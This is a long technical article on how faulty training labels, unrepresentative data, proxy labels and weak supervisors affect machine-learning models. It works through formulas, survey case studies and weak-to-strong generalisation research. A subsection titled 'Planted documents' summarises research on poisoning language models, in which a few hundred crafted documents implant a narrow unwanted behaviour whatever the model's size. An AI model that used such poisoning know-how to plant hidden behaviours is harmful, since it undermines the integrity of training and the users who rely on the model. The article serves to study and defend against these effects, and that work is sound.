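Yes-or-no labels can go wrong in two ways. Let $p$ be the true probability that a person with certain inputs has the condition. Let $a$ be the share of true positives that the records miss, and $b$ the share of true negatives that they wrongly list as positive. A positive record is then either a real case that the records caught, which has probability $(1-a)p$, or a false positive, which has probability $b(1-p)$. Adding these gives the recorded probability:

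$$q = (1-a)p + b(1-p) = (1-a-b)\,p + b$$

Menon and colleagues prove a general version in which $a$ and $b$ can vary with the input. They assume $a+b$ is less than 1. If it were 1, everyone would have the same recorded probability, so the labels would carry no information about who has the condition.

The table shows what a model would learn from two kinds of faulty labels. The right-hand column has the same flip rates as group B.

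| True probability | Recorded, with 20% errors in both directions | Recorded, with 40% of positives missed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26% | 6% |
| 30% | 38% | 18% |
| 50% | 50% | 30% |
| 70% | 62% | 42% |
| 90% | 74% | 54% |

Equal errors of 20% move every probability towards 50%, but none of them crosses it. With enough data, a model that answers yes above 50% will therefore make the same decisions as one trained on perfect labels. Menon and colleagues prove that this holds even if the error rate varies from one input to another, as long as it is the same in both directions and below one half. If $e(x)$ is the error rate at input $x$, then

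$$q-\tfrac{1}{2} = \left(1-2e(x)\right)\left(p-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Because $1-2e(x)$ is positive, $q$ and $p$ are always on the same side of one half. In the simulation with the dividing line, the model learned the wrong probabilities but still made the correct decision for 99.46% of new points. The researchers' guarantee weakens as the highest error rate, $e$, approaches 50%. It limits the model's excess mistakes on the true labels to $1/(1-2e)$ times those on the recorded labels, which is 1.7 times when $e$ is 20% and 10 times when it is 45%.

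At other cut-offs, label errors can change the decision. Suppose a clinic screens everyone whose risk is above 10%. With 20% errors in both directions, even a person with no risk has a 20% chance of being labelled positive. A model that learned this probability would lead the clinic to screen everyone. Random errors in yes-or-no labels can therefore distort a model's probabilities even though they favour neither answer. When most people are healthy, more healthy people are wrongly labelled positive than sick people are wrongly labelled negative, so the errors do not cancel out. Chew and colleagues cite research that also found systematic bias in models trained on labels with only unsystematic errors.

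Missed cases also raise the true probability needed to pass a 50% cut-off. When $a=0.4$ and $b=0$, the recorded probability is $0.6p$, which exceeds 50% only if the true probability $p$ exceeds about 83%. A patient with an 80% chance of having the condition gets a score of 48%, so the model classifies them as not having it. Lowering the cut-off to 30% would restore the right decisions, but the developer would need an accurate estimate of $a$ to make this correction.

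Fixed rates are a simplification, since people find some examples harder to label than others. Gu, Masotto and colleagues (2021), in *An Instance-Dependent Simulation Framework for Learning with Label Noise*, tested how well fixed rates describe real mistakes. They took 10,000 small photographs with about 50 human labels each and compared these labels with three simulations. The first flipped every label at the same rate, the second used rates that depended on the true category, and the third used weak image classifiers as stand-in raters, so difficult pictures attracted more mistakes. At the lowest error level, their distances from the human labels were 0.207, 0.196 and 0.180 respectively, where 0 is a perfect match. The stand-in raters also came closest at the two higher levels. Their lead was modest, though, and the researchers had to increase the number of human mistakes, which were rare,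 to make the comparison. The formula is probably a fair first approximation for simple pictures, but it is a poor one for a label such as a doctor's diagnosis, where the chance of a mistake may depend on who the patient is.

### When the ranking survives

Some decisions need only a ranking. A care programme with 100 places has to find the 100 sickest patients, and it doesn't matter whether their scores are accurate as probabilities. Fixed flip rates preserve this ranking because $q$ rises in a straight line with $p$ in the formula, so a person with a higher true probability always has a higher recorded one. This is true even if the records miss 40% of cases, provided the miss rate is the same for everyone.

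The ranking can fail when the rates differ between groups. If a patient in group B has a true probability of 60% and a patient in group A has one of 40%, the model learns 36% for the first and 40% for the second, so it ranks the patient who is less likely to be sick higher. The order within each group is still correct, so a developer who checked one group at a time would find nothing wrong. Chang and colleagues, who studied unequal medical testing, therefore also measured how often a model ranked a sick patient from one group above a healthy patient from the other.

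Errors that depend on a patient's symptoms can also distort the ranking of patients within a group. Chang and colleagues prove that, under simplified conditions, the ranking stays correct if doctors decide whom to test using the same signs that determine who is ill. Doctors who test too few patients will then mainly miss sick patients with weaker signs, who belong lower in the ranking anyway. If doctors look for the wrong signs, they can miss patients at any level of risk, including the highest, and a model will learn to rank those patients too low. In the researchers' simulations, the gap in accuracy between groups widened as the signs doctors used diverged from those that determine illness.

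Menon and colleagues identify a broader class of errors that preserve the order. The errors must be most common where the truth is most uncertain, and the rate of missed positives minus the rate of false positives must not increase with the true probability. Raters who make mistakes mainly on borderline cases could meet both conditions.

They also give an example where the order breaks down. Suppose the error rate in both directions is half the true probability, so labellers do worst on the most clear-cut positives. A case with a true probability of 70% is then labelled positive 56% of the time, while a case at 95% is labelled positive only 52% of the time. The model ranks the two cases the wrong way round, but still answers yes to both because both figures are above 50%. Good yes-or-no decisions therefore don't show that a model's ranking is sound.

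### Many truths fit the same records

An algorithm cannot work out the true rate of a condition from faulty records alone, because different true rates can produce the same records. Group B's recorded rate of 24% could mean that the condition affects 24% of the group and no cases are missing, that it affects 40% and two fifths of cases are missing, or that it affects 60% and three fifths are missing.

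Additional inputs give the algorithm more to work with but don't generally settle the matter. Rearranging the flip-rate formula gives

$$p = \frac{q-b}{1-a-b}$$

so anyone who knows $a$ and $b$ can calculate the true probability. Without them, every pair of rates that keeps $p$ between 0 and 1 for all patients is a possible explanation. Suppose the recorded probabilities range from 10% for the patients who seem healthiest to 50% for those who seem sickest. If the labels are perfect, the true probabilities have the same range. If the records miss 40% of cases, the true range is about 17% to 83%. If they miss half the cases and also list 10% of healthy people as ill, it is 0% to 100%. All three explanations predict exactly the same records, so no amount of data and no learning algorithm can choose between them.

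Statisticians call such a problem non-identifiable. Zhang, Tian and Li (2026), in *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood*, describe the problem and get around it by assuming that the logarithm of the odds of having the condition is a weighted sum of known features, none of them redundant. Roughly, the true probability then approaches 0 at one extreme of that sum and 1 at the other. If the recorded probability levels off at 60% instead of approaching 1, they can infer that the records miss 40% of cases. In tests on simulated and real data, their method performed nearly as well as one with access to the true labels.

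However, the result depends on the assumed shape. The true probability might itself level off at 60%, because two fifths of the patients with the most alarming symptoms are healthy. Error-free records would then look the same as the faulty ones, and the method would change labels that were right.

The problem is harder when flip rates vary with the input. According to *Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning under a Structural Causal Model* (2021), researchers generally cannot determine such rates from data, and most often assume that flip rates depend only on the true label. That assumption rules out the errors that most damage rankings. Other methods assume an upper limit on the rates or require extra information about them.

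Collecting several labels for each example can help. *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (2023) discusses an earlier finding that recovering the flip rates requires at least three informative labels per example. But extra labels help only if their errors differ, and raters often make the same mistakes.

Information from outside the records can settle the question. If a developer knew that both groups were equally ill and that group A's records were complete, comparing 24% with 40% would show that group B's records miss two fifths of cases. The dataset itself cannot show that the groups are equally ill. Petersen and colleagues point out that in medical data generally, a difference between groups could come from biased labels or from a real difference in health, and observational data alone cannot distinguish the two. They suggest consulting medical experts, comparing the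 labels with other measures of health, or running a dedicated experiment.

### Test sets with the same errors

When test labels share the errors of the training labels, the effect on the test score depends on whether a model can predict those errors.

Suppose that 400 of 1,000 people in group B have the condition, but only 240 of them have a positive record. Suppose also that all 400 have distinctive symptoms, so a good enough model could identify every one of them. If the records missed the other 160 at random, 60% of the people with these symptoms would have a positive record. A model that answers yes above 50% would then identify all 400 correctly. Its measured accuracy would be only 84%, because 160 of its correct answers contradict the records.

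Now suppose the 160 missed people all have a form of the condition that doctors fail to recognise. People with those symptoms never have a positive record, so the model learns to answer no for them. Its answers match the records, so it scores 100% on the test. Its true accuracy is 84%, and it misses 40% of the people who have the condition. A model that identified all 400 would score 84% on this test, and the developer would probably reject it.

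Petersen and colleagues conclude that random label errors can make a model look worse than it is, while systematic errors in both training and test data produce a worse model whose faults the test cannot detect.

Tests of a model's probabilities have the same weakness. The model that gives everyone in group B a 24% risk seems perfectly calibrated, since 24% of them have a positive record. Its average squared loss on the recorded labels is 0.18 for group B and 0.24 for group A. Lower is better, so the model seems to work better for the group with incomplete records, but the loss for group B is 0.27 when measured against people's true condition.

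A developer might instead limit one kind of mistake, such as by requiring a tool to miss no more than 5% of malignant tumours. Zhang and colleagues warn that a tool calibrated on faulty labels will systematically violate such limits when judged by the true labels. In the example of the unrecognised symptoms, the model finds all the recorded cases but only 240 of the 400 real ones.

Wrong labels also affect some of the best-known test sets in machine learning. For *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) examined ten of these sets, covering images, text and audio. An algorithm flagged suspicious labels, and five crowd workers checked each flagged example, except in the two largest sets, where they checked only a sample. The workers confirmed about half of the suspected errors. The researchers estimate that an average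 of at least 3.3% of labels were wrong across the ten sets, and about 6% in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. They found that most of the errors were systematic.

Northcutt and colleagues then tested image classifiers on the mislabelled pictures for which the workers had agreed on a better label. Larger models matched the original, wrong labels more often than smaller ones did, and the corrected labels less often. The researchers distinguish this from ordinary overfitting, in which a model does well only on the examples it trained on, because these models reproduced labelling errors on pictures they had not trained on.

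At the error rates the researchers found, correcting the labels had little practical effect and did not change the overall ranking of the models. But they calculated that if the share of mislabelled pictures in ImageNet rose by 6%, ResNet-18 would do better on the corrected labels than ResNet-50, a larger model of the same design. A developer who had only the original labels would still pick ResNet-50.

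## What more data corrects and what it leaves in place

A large dataset can make up for labels that are nearly all wrong, as long as the wrong ones don't favour a particular answer. It does much less when whole groups of people are missing from it. Adding more facts about each person or records from more places can even make a model worse.

### A hundred random labels for each correct one

Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, tested how much random label error an image classifier could tolerate. They kept a fixed set of correctly labelled pictures and added randomly labelled ones, whereas most earlier experiments had replaced correct labels with wrong ones, leaving fewer correct examples as the errors rose. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they added up to 100 random labels for each correct one, and their best network still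 read more than 90% of new digits correctly. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, a network reached 85% accuracy with ten random labels for each correct one.

If a training set has 100 random labels for each correct one, pictures of a handwritten 7 are labeled "7" about 10.9% of the time and each of the other nine digits 9.9% of the time, because a random label has a one in ten chance of being "7". A model that learns these shares and picks the most likely label will answer "7". It needs only enough examples to detect a difference of one percentage point. During training, the parameter updates from random labels roughly cancel, while those from correct labels add up.

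Overcoming random labels takes a much bigger dataset. With ten random labels for each correct one, the network needed about 2,000 correctly labeled pictures to reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, or 22,000 pictures in all. With fifty, it needed about 10,000 correctly labeled pictures, or 510,000 in all. Once the network had enough data, adding more helped little. For the same total amount of data, correct labels always gave better results than labels diluted with random ones.

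Rolnick and colleagues then made the errors less random by skewing them towards particular digits, such as those that a network tends to confuse with the true one. They used 20 unreliable labels for each correct one. Accuracy hardly changed until the most common wrong label was about as frequent as the right one. So the result also covers systematic label errors that depend only on the true category and leave the correct label as the most common one.

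These experiments don't cover labeling errors that depend on the picture. A badly written 7 was no more likely to get a wrong label than a neat one. If raters mistook most sevens with a bar through the stem for fours, "4" would be the most common label for barred sevens, and more pictures of them would reinforce the network's mistake.

The 2017 result holds for the errors it tested, so a developer who relies on it is assuming that the raters made errors of that kind. But most of the errors that Northcutt and colleagues found were systematic, and the human mistakes that Gu and colleagues studied depended partly on how difficult the picture was. Northcutt and colleagues also observed in 2021 that some researchers had concluded that label noise was not a major concern, partly because they believed deep learning was naturally robust to it.

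### The arithmetic of missing people

In *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, Meng (2018) derived an exact formula for the error that a coverage gap causes in the simplest case, which is estimating a population's average from a dataset's average.

Take a population of $N$ people, each with an outcome $x$, such as 1 for vaccinated and 0 for unvaccinated. Let $r$ be 1 for the $n$ people in the dataset and 0 for everyone else, and let $f=n/N$ be the share in the dataset. If $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over the whole population, then $\mathbb{E}[r]=f$, and the average among the recorded people is $\mathbb{E}[rx]/\mathbb{E}[r]$. The error is therefore

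$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[rx]}{\mathbb{E}[r]}-\mathbb{E}[x]=\frac{\mathbb{E}[rx]-\mathbb{E}[r]\,\mathbb{E}[x]}{\mathbb{E}[r]}=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(r,x)}{f}$$

The covariance on the right equals the correlation between $r$ and $x$, written $\rho$, times their standard deviations. The standard deviation of $r$ is $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$, because $r$ is 1 for a share $f$ of people and 0 for the rest. Substituting this gives

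$$\text{error}=\rho\times\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}\times\sigma_x=\rho\times\sqrt{\frac{N-n}{n}}\times\sigma_x$$

The three factors are the correlation between the outcome and whether it was recorded, a term for how much of the population is missing, and the spread of the outcome. The formula follows from algebra alone, so it holds for any dataset whose recorded values are correct.

Random sampling works because it selects people by chance, which keeps $\rho$ at around $1/\sqrt{N}$, or about 0.00006 for a population of 250 million. When people choose whether to answer, or a company keeps records only of its customers, nothing keeps $\rho$ that low.

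Suppose a dataset has a million records from a population of 250 million, with a correlation of 0.005, and that half the population has the outcome, so $\sigma_x$ is 0.5. The error is $0.005\times\sqrt{249}\times0.5$, or 3.9 percentage points. A random sample of $m$ people has a typical error of about $\sigma_x/\sqrt{m}$. Setting the two errors equal gives

$$m\approx\frac{1}{\rho^2}\times\frac{n}{N-n}=40{,}000\times\frac{1}{249}\approx160$$

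The million records estimate this average about as accurately as a random sample of 160 people would. Meng calls this number, $m$, the effective sample size. The usual formula, applied to the million records, gives a margin of error of 0.1 points, but the estimate is off by about 4 points, or 40 times that margin.

In this example, a correlation of 0.005 means that the dataset includes 43 of every 10,000 people with the outcome and 37 of every 10,000 without it, a difference that few organisations would notice. Meng estimated a correlation of about -0.005 between answering a large survey before the 2016 US presidential election and saying that one would vote for Donald Trump. With that correlation, answers from 2.3 million people, or 1% of eligible voters, would give an estimate only as accurate as one from a random sample of about 400.

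Whether collecting more data helps depends on what stays the same as the dataset grows. The correlation might stay at 0.005, or people with the outcome might remain 17% more likely to be in the dataset than people without it, as in the example.

| Records | Error if the correlation stays the same | Error if the 17% difference stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 3.9 points | 3.9 points |
| 10 million | 1.2 points | 3.9 points |
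| 125 million | 0.25 points | 3.9 points |

The right-hand column is probably the better guide when an organisation runs the same survey for longer. The error stays constant, as it does with wrong labels. It shrinks only if the new records come disproportionately from the kind of people the old ones missed.

The correlation $\rho$ can't be estimated from the dataset alone, because $r$ is 1 for everyone in it. Meng could estimate it for the election only because the votes were later counted.

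Predictive models are somewhat less vulnerable to unrepresentative samples than surveys are. A model learns an average for each combination of inputs, so the formula applies within each group of similar people. If older people answer more often and the model has everyone's age, it may predict vaccination well at every age even though the dataset's overall average is wrong. Its predictions will still be skewed if vaccinated people answer more often than unvaccinated people of the same age.

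### The vaccination surveys

The COVID-19 pandemic offered an unusually good test of Meng's formula because the US government published counts of vaccinated people that researchers could compare with survey estimates. In *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021), Bradley and colleagues compared three surveys: one that recruited through Facebook and received about 250,000 responses a week, the Census Bureau's large Household Pulse survey, and a much smaller traditional poll by Axios and Ipsos. Both big surveys greatly overestimated vaccination, with very narrow margins of error, while the small poll was much more accurate. In one version of the paper, the researchers calculated that the 250,000 Facebook responses were no more informative about the national rate than a random sample of 20.

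This seems paradoxical because more data misleads people more. One participant in *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021), a discussion on a Columbia University statistics blog, attributes the effect to error bars that count only sampling error.

*Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (Yang, Dempsey and colleagues, 2023) found the same problem with the Facebook survey in India, where only 40% of adults actively used Facebook and 76% of those users were men. Even after the usual statistical adjustments, 74% of respondents had been to college, compared with 13% of the population. The survey's vaccination estimates were 25 to 45 percentage points too high, and Yang and colleagues calculated that its 25,000 weekly responses were as accurate as a random sample of two people. A telephone survey about a tenth of the size was 5 to 20 points too high.

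Smaller surveys can also be inaccurate. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 German surveys with a vaccination benchmark and found statistically significant errors in 29 of them. Of those 29, 24 overestimated the vaccination rate.

### The survey team's reply

Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021) replied to Bradley and colleagues in *Big data, big problems*, on behalf of the Carnegie Mellon University team that ran the Facebook survey. They agreed that the survey overestimated vaccination and that a large sample doesn't guarantee accuracy. They mainly objected that the effective sample size depends on the question. They had designed the survey to detect sudden local rises in symptoms, which takes many responses from each county every day. If a survey is always 15 points too high, subtracting last week's figure from this week's removes the error.

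They also tested how well the survey ranked the states by vaccination rate, which a government might want to know when deciding where to send help. A random sample of 20 people couldn't rank 50 states, but matching the survey's ranking would have taken a random sample of nearly 4,000 on 27 March 2021, one of its worst days on this measure, and 15,000 to 20,000 by the summer.

A later analysis by Yang and colleagues supports this. They estimated that each week of the US survey was as informative as a random sample of about 15 people for the national vaccination rate, and about 10,000 for the change in that rate from one week to the next. A sample of 10,000 is still a small fraction of the responses the survey collected, but it is clearly useful.

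Reinhart and Tibshirani's second objection was that the correlation $\rho$ is a poor measure of a survey's quality. They imagined a population split into two equal groups, in which the second group is half as likely as the first to be vaccinated and a quarter as likely to answer. In this example, the survey's estimate is always 1.2 times the true rate, so it is 18% when the true rate is 15%, and 72% when the true rate is 60%. The error and the correlation both grow, the error from 3 points to 12, although nobody has become more or less willing to answer.

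The example also shows a limit to the defence that a biased survey can still track trends. A survey that always reports 1.2 times the truth overstates every increase by a fifth, so subtracting one estimate from another removes most of the error but not all. Bradley and colleagues had complained that both big surveys exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising. Reinhart and Tibshirani point out that the survey's estimates rose in step with the official figures in nearly every state. This is weak evidence because the number of vaccinated people could only go up, and the state rankings are a harder test.

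Reinhart and Tibshirani's last objection matters most for labelled data. Meng's formula assumes that the recorded values are true, as Meng says, but people misread questions and lie. Reinhart and Tibshirani imagine a perfectly random sample in which an intimidating interviewer makes everyone claim to be vaccinated. If half the population is vaccinated, the estimate is 50 points too high, and anyone who used the formula to calculate $\rho$ from that error would wrongly blame the sampling. In another example, only vaccinated people respond, but half of them misread the question and answer "no". The survey reports 50%, which happens to be right, so the formula reveals no fault.

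The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest, since neither defends the Facebook survey's estimate of the national rate. The survey is useful for comparing weeks or places only if its bias stays steady across them, and checking that also requires an outside measure of the truth.

### More facts about each person

A developer can also enlarge a dataset by recording more about each person. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that this can do harm when the label is a proxy. The result is an exception to the conventional view that extra inputs are mostly harmless because a model will ignore any that don't help it predict.

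Their main example is a tool that predicts whether someone will commit another crime, trained on arrest records. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood, and suppose that where people live has little effect on how often they offend. The person in the heavily policed neighbourhood has probably committed fewer crimes, because each crime there is more likely to lead to an arrest, and so is probably less likely to offend again. But that person is more likely to be arrested again, so a model that has the neighbourhood as an input will raise their score when it should lower it. Without that input, the model would give both people the same score, which is closer to the truth.

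A line of algebra gives the general condition. Let $y$ be the true outcome, $f$ the prediction without the extra input, and $d$ the amount by which the extra input changes that prediction. The change in squared error is

$$(f+d-y)^2-(f-y)^2=d^2-2d\,(y-f)$$

The first term is never negative, so any change to a prediction adds to the error. The second term reduces the error if the change moves the prediction towards the truth. When the label is the true outcome, a well-trained model changes its predictions only where that reduces the error on average. When the label is a proxy, the model makes the changes that reduce its error in predicting the proxy, and they may move the prediction away from the truth or overshoot it. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that an extra input does harm if, among people who are alike in the other inputs, it is associated with a higher proxy but a lower true outcome,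 or the reverse. The simplest version of the proof assumes that the prediction changes linearly with the input. They also prove that extra inputs help when the proxy differs from the truth only by independent random error.

Researchers tested whether removing inputs could reduce the error caused by a wrong label, using a synthetic version of the data behind the health-care tool that predicted cost instead of illness. One model was trained to predict each patient's future cost from 150 inputs, and a second from 128, without past costs or demographic details. Regardless of how many places the programme had, the smaller model selected more patients who went on to have at least three chronic conditions, and more Black patients. It was trained on the same wrong label but had less information with which to reproduce the error.

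Removing inputs doesn't always help. The researchers also used records of 25,918 people arrested for felonies in a large US county. Nobody knows which of these people really reoffended, so the researchers simulated reoffending under a range of assumptions. Leaving out the neighbourhood helped if people in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age and record, and hurt if they were sufficiently more likely to. The arrest data don't show which is true, so a developer has to decide using other knowledge about crime and policing.

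### More places

Hospitals often pool their records because each has too few patients alone. Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, studied when pooling makes models worse. They used records from 12 US hospitals to predict which intensive-care patients would die. Death is one of the most reliable labels in medicine, so mislabelling is unlikely to explain their results.

The researchers usually trained a model on 1,500 patients from one hospital and tested it on 400 others from the same hospital. They scored each model on how reliably it ranked patients who died above those who survived (0.5 is chance). Adding a second hospital's records had mixed effects. Records from the same outside hospital raised the score by 0.08 at one hospital and lowered it by 0.01 at another.

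They then looked for a way to choose which records to add. They trained a simple classifier to tell two hospitals' patients apart, and treated the hospitals as similar if the classifier did this poorly. At one hospital, a model trained on all the local data scored 0.842. Adding the three most similar hospitals raised this to 0.855, and adding the three least similar lowered it to 0.826, although both additions made the dataset much larger. Differences in patients' age, sex and race did not reliably predict which records would help.

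Extra records reduce sampling error, but they also make the model fit the patients they came from. At one hospital only 1.9% of patients died, compared with 5–10% at the others, so the same signs may well have meant something different there. Whether the extra records help depends on which effect is larger. A hospital with very little data of its own has more to gain from the records of dissimilar patients than one with plenty.

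These differences are small, and luck may account for part of them, because a test set of 400 patients would typically include only 20 to 40 deaths. The similarity measure also only modestly predicted how accuracy changed when a model moved between hospitals (a correlation of −0.30). For one hospital, adding even the least similar records slightly improved a neural network, which fits the common belief that such models benefit more from additional data. A developer can still test whether a new source helps before adding it permanently, as long as the test patients come from the place where the model will be used.

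### Larger models

Developers usually enlarge the model along with the dataset. In Rolnick and colleagues' experiments, larger networks were less affected by random labels, but Northcutt and colleagues' 2021 results suggest that enlarging the model can hurt when the errors follow a pattern.

Among 34 classifiers tested on ImageNet's mislabelled pictures, NASNet, a large model, ranked first on the original labels but 29th on the corrected ones, while the small ResNet-18 rose from last to first. Thirteen models showed the same trend on CIFAR-10.

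Both findings could come from the same ability. A larger model can represent finer patterns, so it can better pick out a faint but consistent signal among random labels. If raters consistently mistake one kind of picture for another, their mistake is also a consistent signal the model can pick out.

Northcutt and colleagues call this an intuitive hypothesis and leave the cause open. Researchers may instead have chosen the designs of newer, larger models because they scored well on the faulty test labels. The method might also have biased the ImageNet ranking. Northcutt's team used ResNet-50's predictions to find suspicious labels, and counted a label as correctable only when most of the crowd workers preferred the algorithm's suggestion. That could favour models that resemble ResNet-50, which rose to second place. The models tested were image classifiers from before 2021, so the result gives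 a reason to check today's models for the same effect but doesn't show that they have it.

### Planted documents

The errors so far were accidental, but someone might also add bad examples on purpose, which researchers call data poisoning. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that the effect of such examples depended on their number and hardly on their share of the dataset. The researchers trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on ordinary text mixed with a few documents designed to teach one narrow, unwanted behaviour. About 250 of these documents had a similar effect on all the models, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

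This result differs from the MNIST experiments because of how much the good examples contradict the bad ones. Those networks coped with a hundred random labels for each correct one, whereas here an enormous majority of good documents failed to outweigh a few hundred bad ones. In MNIST, the correct labels on many other sevens outweigh a randomly mislabelled 7. But someone who plants documents can make them all teach the same thing about a situation that ordinary text almost never covers, so extra clean text adds almost nothing that contradicts them.

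Ordinary mislabelling is usually less concentrated than planted errors, because nobody made the mistakes consistent or placed them where correct examples were missing. Souly and colleagues' result therefore doesn't imply that 250 accidental mistakes would have a comparable effect. But accidental errors can have nearly the same effect as planted ones when they are consistent and confined to a rare kind of case. If doctors never recognise an unusual form of a disease, for example, a million correct records of the common form would not correct the mistake. The dataset's overall error rate could still be tiny, so a developer who looked only at that figure would see no reason to worry.

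## How much of a supervisor's error a stronger model inherits

The strongest reason to expect a model to do better than its labels is that pretraining may already have taught it the concept, so even faulty labels only need to indicate which concept is meant. This is consistent with the rule that training pulls a model towards the average recorded label, because that rule describes the result of training on plenty of data. Developers often adapt a pretrained model with a short run on a modest dataset, which may not reach that result.

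### Weak supervisors and strong students

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this idea at OpenAI. They were worried about future models whose work people could not check, which would make human raters the weaker party. To study the problem with existing models, they put a small model in the human's place. They trained it on correct labels for a task, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels. The small model is the weak supervisor and the large one is the student. For comparison, they also trained the large model on correct labels, which gave a ceiling. Weak-to-strong generalisation occurs when the student outperforms its supervisor, and the researchers measured it as the share of the performance gap recovered:

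$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between supervisor and ceiling. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, points out that a student that perfectly imitates its supervisor, including its flaws, recovers none of it.

The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much computing power to pretrain as the smallest. The researchers used three kinds of task.

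| Task | Share of the gap recovered with ordinary training | Most successful fix |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions, on subjects such as ethics and common sense | Often above 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student's confidence in its own answers: nearly 80% |
| Chess puzzles: find the best move | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, above 40% with some closer in size to the student | Training a chain of models of increasing size: higher, especially for large students |
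| Reward modelling: predict which of two chatbot answers a person preferred | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | Extra training on the text of the answers, without the preferences: 10 to 20 points higher |

The students almost always beat their supervisors. The fix for the language questions changed what the student learned from, so that each target was part supervisor's label and part the student's own current answer, rounded to yes or no:

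$$\text{target}=(1-\alpha)\times\text{label}+\alpha\times\text{student's answer}$$

For the largest students, $\alpha$ rose to 0.75 during training, so the student's own answer eventually counted three times as much as the label. This raised typical recovery from about 25% to nearly 80% when the smallest supervisor trained the largest student. The method slightly hurt smaller students, presumably because their own answers were less worth reinforcing.

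One objection is that the GPT-4 models had probably seen many of these tasks during pretraining. Burns and colleagues therefore ran a similar test on photographs, using a student that had learned from images without category labels. The supervisor was right 56.6% of the time. The student was right 64.2% of the time when trained on the supervisor's labels and 74.9% when trained on correct labels.

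The result for reward models was the weakest, and it matters most for chatbots because developers use reward models to train them. Burns and colleagues conclude that ordinary human feedback will probably work poorly for models much more capable than people. The "correct" labels for the reward-model task were also people's choices, so the experiment measured how well the stronger model recovered human preferences and couldn't show whether it had learned anything better.

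A student model can also outperform a weak supervisor without having benefited from the training. On the chess puzzles, some large students did worse after learning from very weak supervisors than the same models did with no training on labels.

### Which mistakes the students copied

Burns and colleagues expected that a student with unlimited data would imitate its supervisor perfectly and recover none of the gap. Their students began to move towards perfect imitation even with limited data. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its true accuracy on reward modelling often rose and then fell within a single pass through the training data. Stopping training when true accuracy peaked would have raised recovery by about 5 points for reward modelling and 15 for the language questions, but finding the peak requires correct labels.

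The students also agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have copied some mistakes. Larger students copied fewer of them. Northcutt and colleagues found the opposite with image classifiers, where larger models matched the wrong labels more often. One likely reason is that Northcutt's classifiers learned their categories from the faulty dataset, while the students had already learned most of what they needed elsewhere and saw the faulty labels only briefly.

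How much of the supervisor's error a student copied depended heavily on the kind of error. In one experiment, the supervisor used a subset of the features available to the student, so the student could reproduce its answers exactly, and it did little better than the supervisor. When the researchers instead flipped labels at random, keeping the same overall accuracy, the student was much more accurate than its labels. When they flipped the labels of the longest questions, students learned that simple pattern much faster than they learned a real supervisor's mistakes.

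### The part of an error that passes through

A geometric argument explains these differences. Suppose a teacher marks handwritten essays, and a model learns to predict the marks from typed copies. The teacher gives extra credit for length and for neat handwriting, neither of which should count. If $f$ is an essay's true quality, the teacher's mark is

$$g=f+aL+bH$$

where $L$ measures length and $H$ neatness. Suppose that both have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and that neatness is unrelated to anything in the typed text. The teacher's average squared error is then $a^2+b^2$. The model can work out an essay's length but has no access to the handwriting. Its best prediction of the mark is therefore $f+aL$, because the effects of handwriting average out among essays with the same text. Its squared error is $a^2$.

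If the teacher's squared error is 5, with 1 from length and 4 from handwriting, the model inherits an error of 1. If length contributes 4 and handwriting 1, the model inherits an error of 4, even though the teacher is equally accurate in both cases.

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give the general version. They treat functions as points in space, with distance measured by squared error. A student trained on unlimited labels moves to the closest point to the labels among the functions it can represent, which mathematicians call a projection. This splits the supervisor's error $e$ into two parts at right angles, $e_{\parallel}$, which the student can represent, and $e_{\perp}$, which it cannot. By Pythagoras' theorem,

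$$\|e\|^2=\|e_{\parallel}\|^2+\|e_{\perp}\|^2$$

The student keeps $e_{\parallel}$ in full and discards $e_{\perp}$. Its squared error is $A+\|e_{\parallel}\|^2$, where $A$ is the error it would make with perfect labels. In the essay example, $A$ is 0 because the model can represent true quality exactly. In Li and Cai's example, $A$ is 2, and a supervisor with an error of 5 produces a student with an error of either 3 or 6, depending on the size of $e_{\parallel}$. In the second case, the student does worse than the supervisor.

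These formulas require squared loss and a student that learns by projection. They don't fit a large language model well, because it receives the same text as its small supervisor and can probably represent nearly everything the supervisor does. The large model more likely avoids some of the supervisor's errors because its training run is too short to learn them. Li and Cai extend their analysis to students whose training stops early, as long as their outputs respond linearly to the labels. Such students learn some patterns almost completely and others only in part.

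Wrong labels can even help a student of this kind. Suppose the true value is 1 and the training method makes the student output half of whatever label it is given. The student then outputs 0.5 if the label is correct, but outputs the true value if the label is wrongly set to 2.

Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, removed some of the assumptions behind earlier accounts, including that the student can represent the truth. Their result also covers log loss. Averaged over the randomness of training, it says that

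$$\text{student's error}\le\text{supervisor's error}-\text{disagreement}+\epsilon$$

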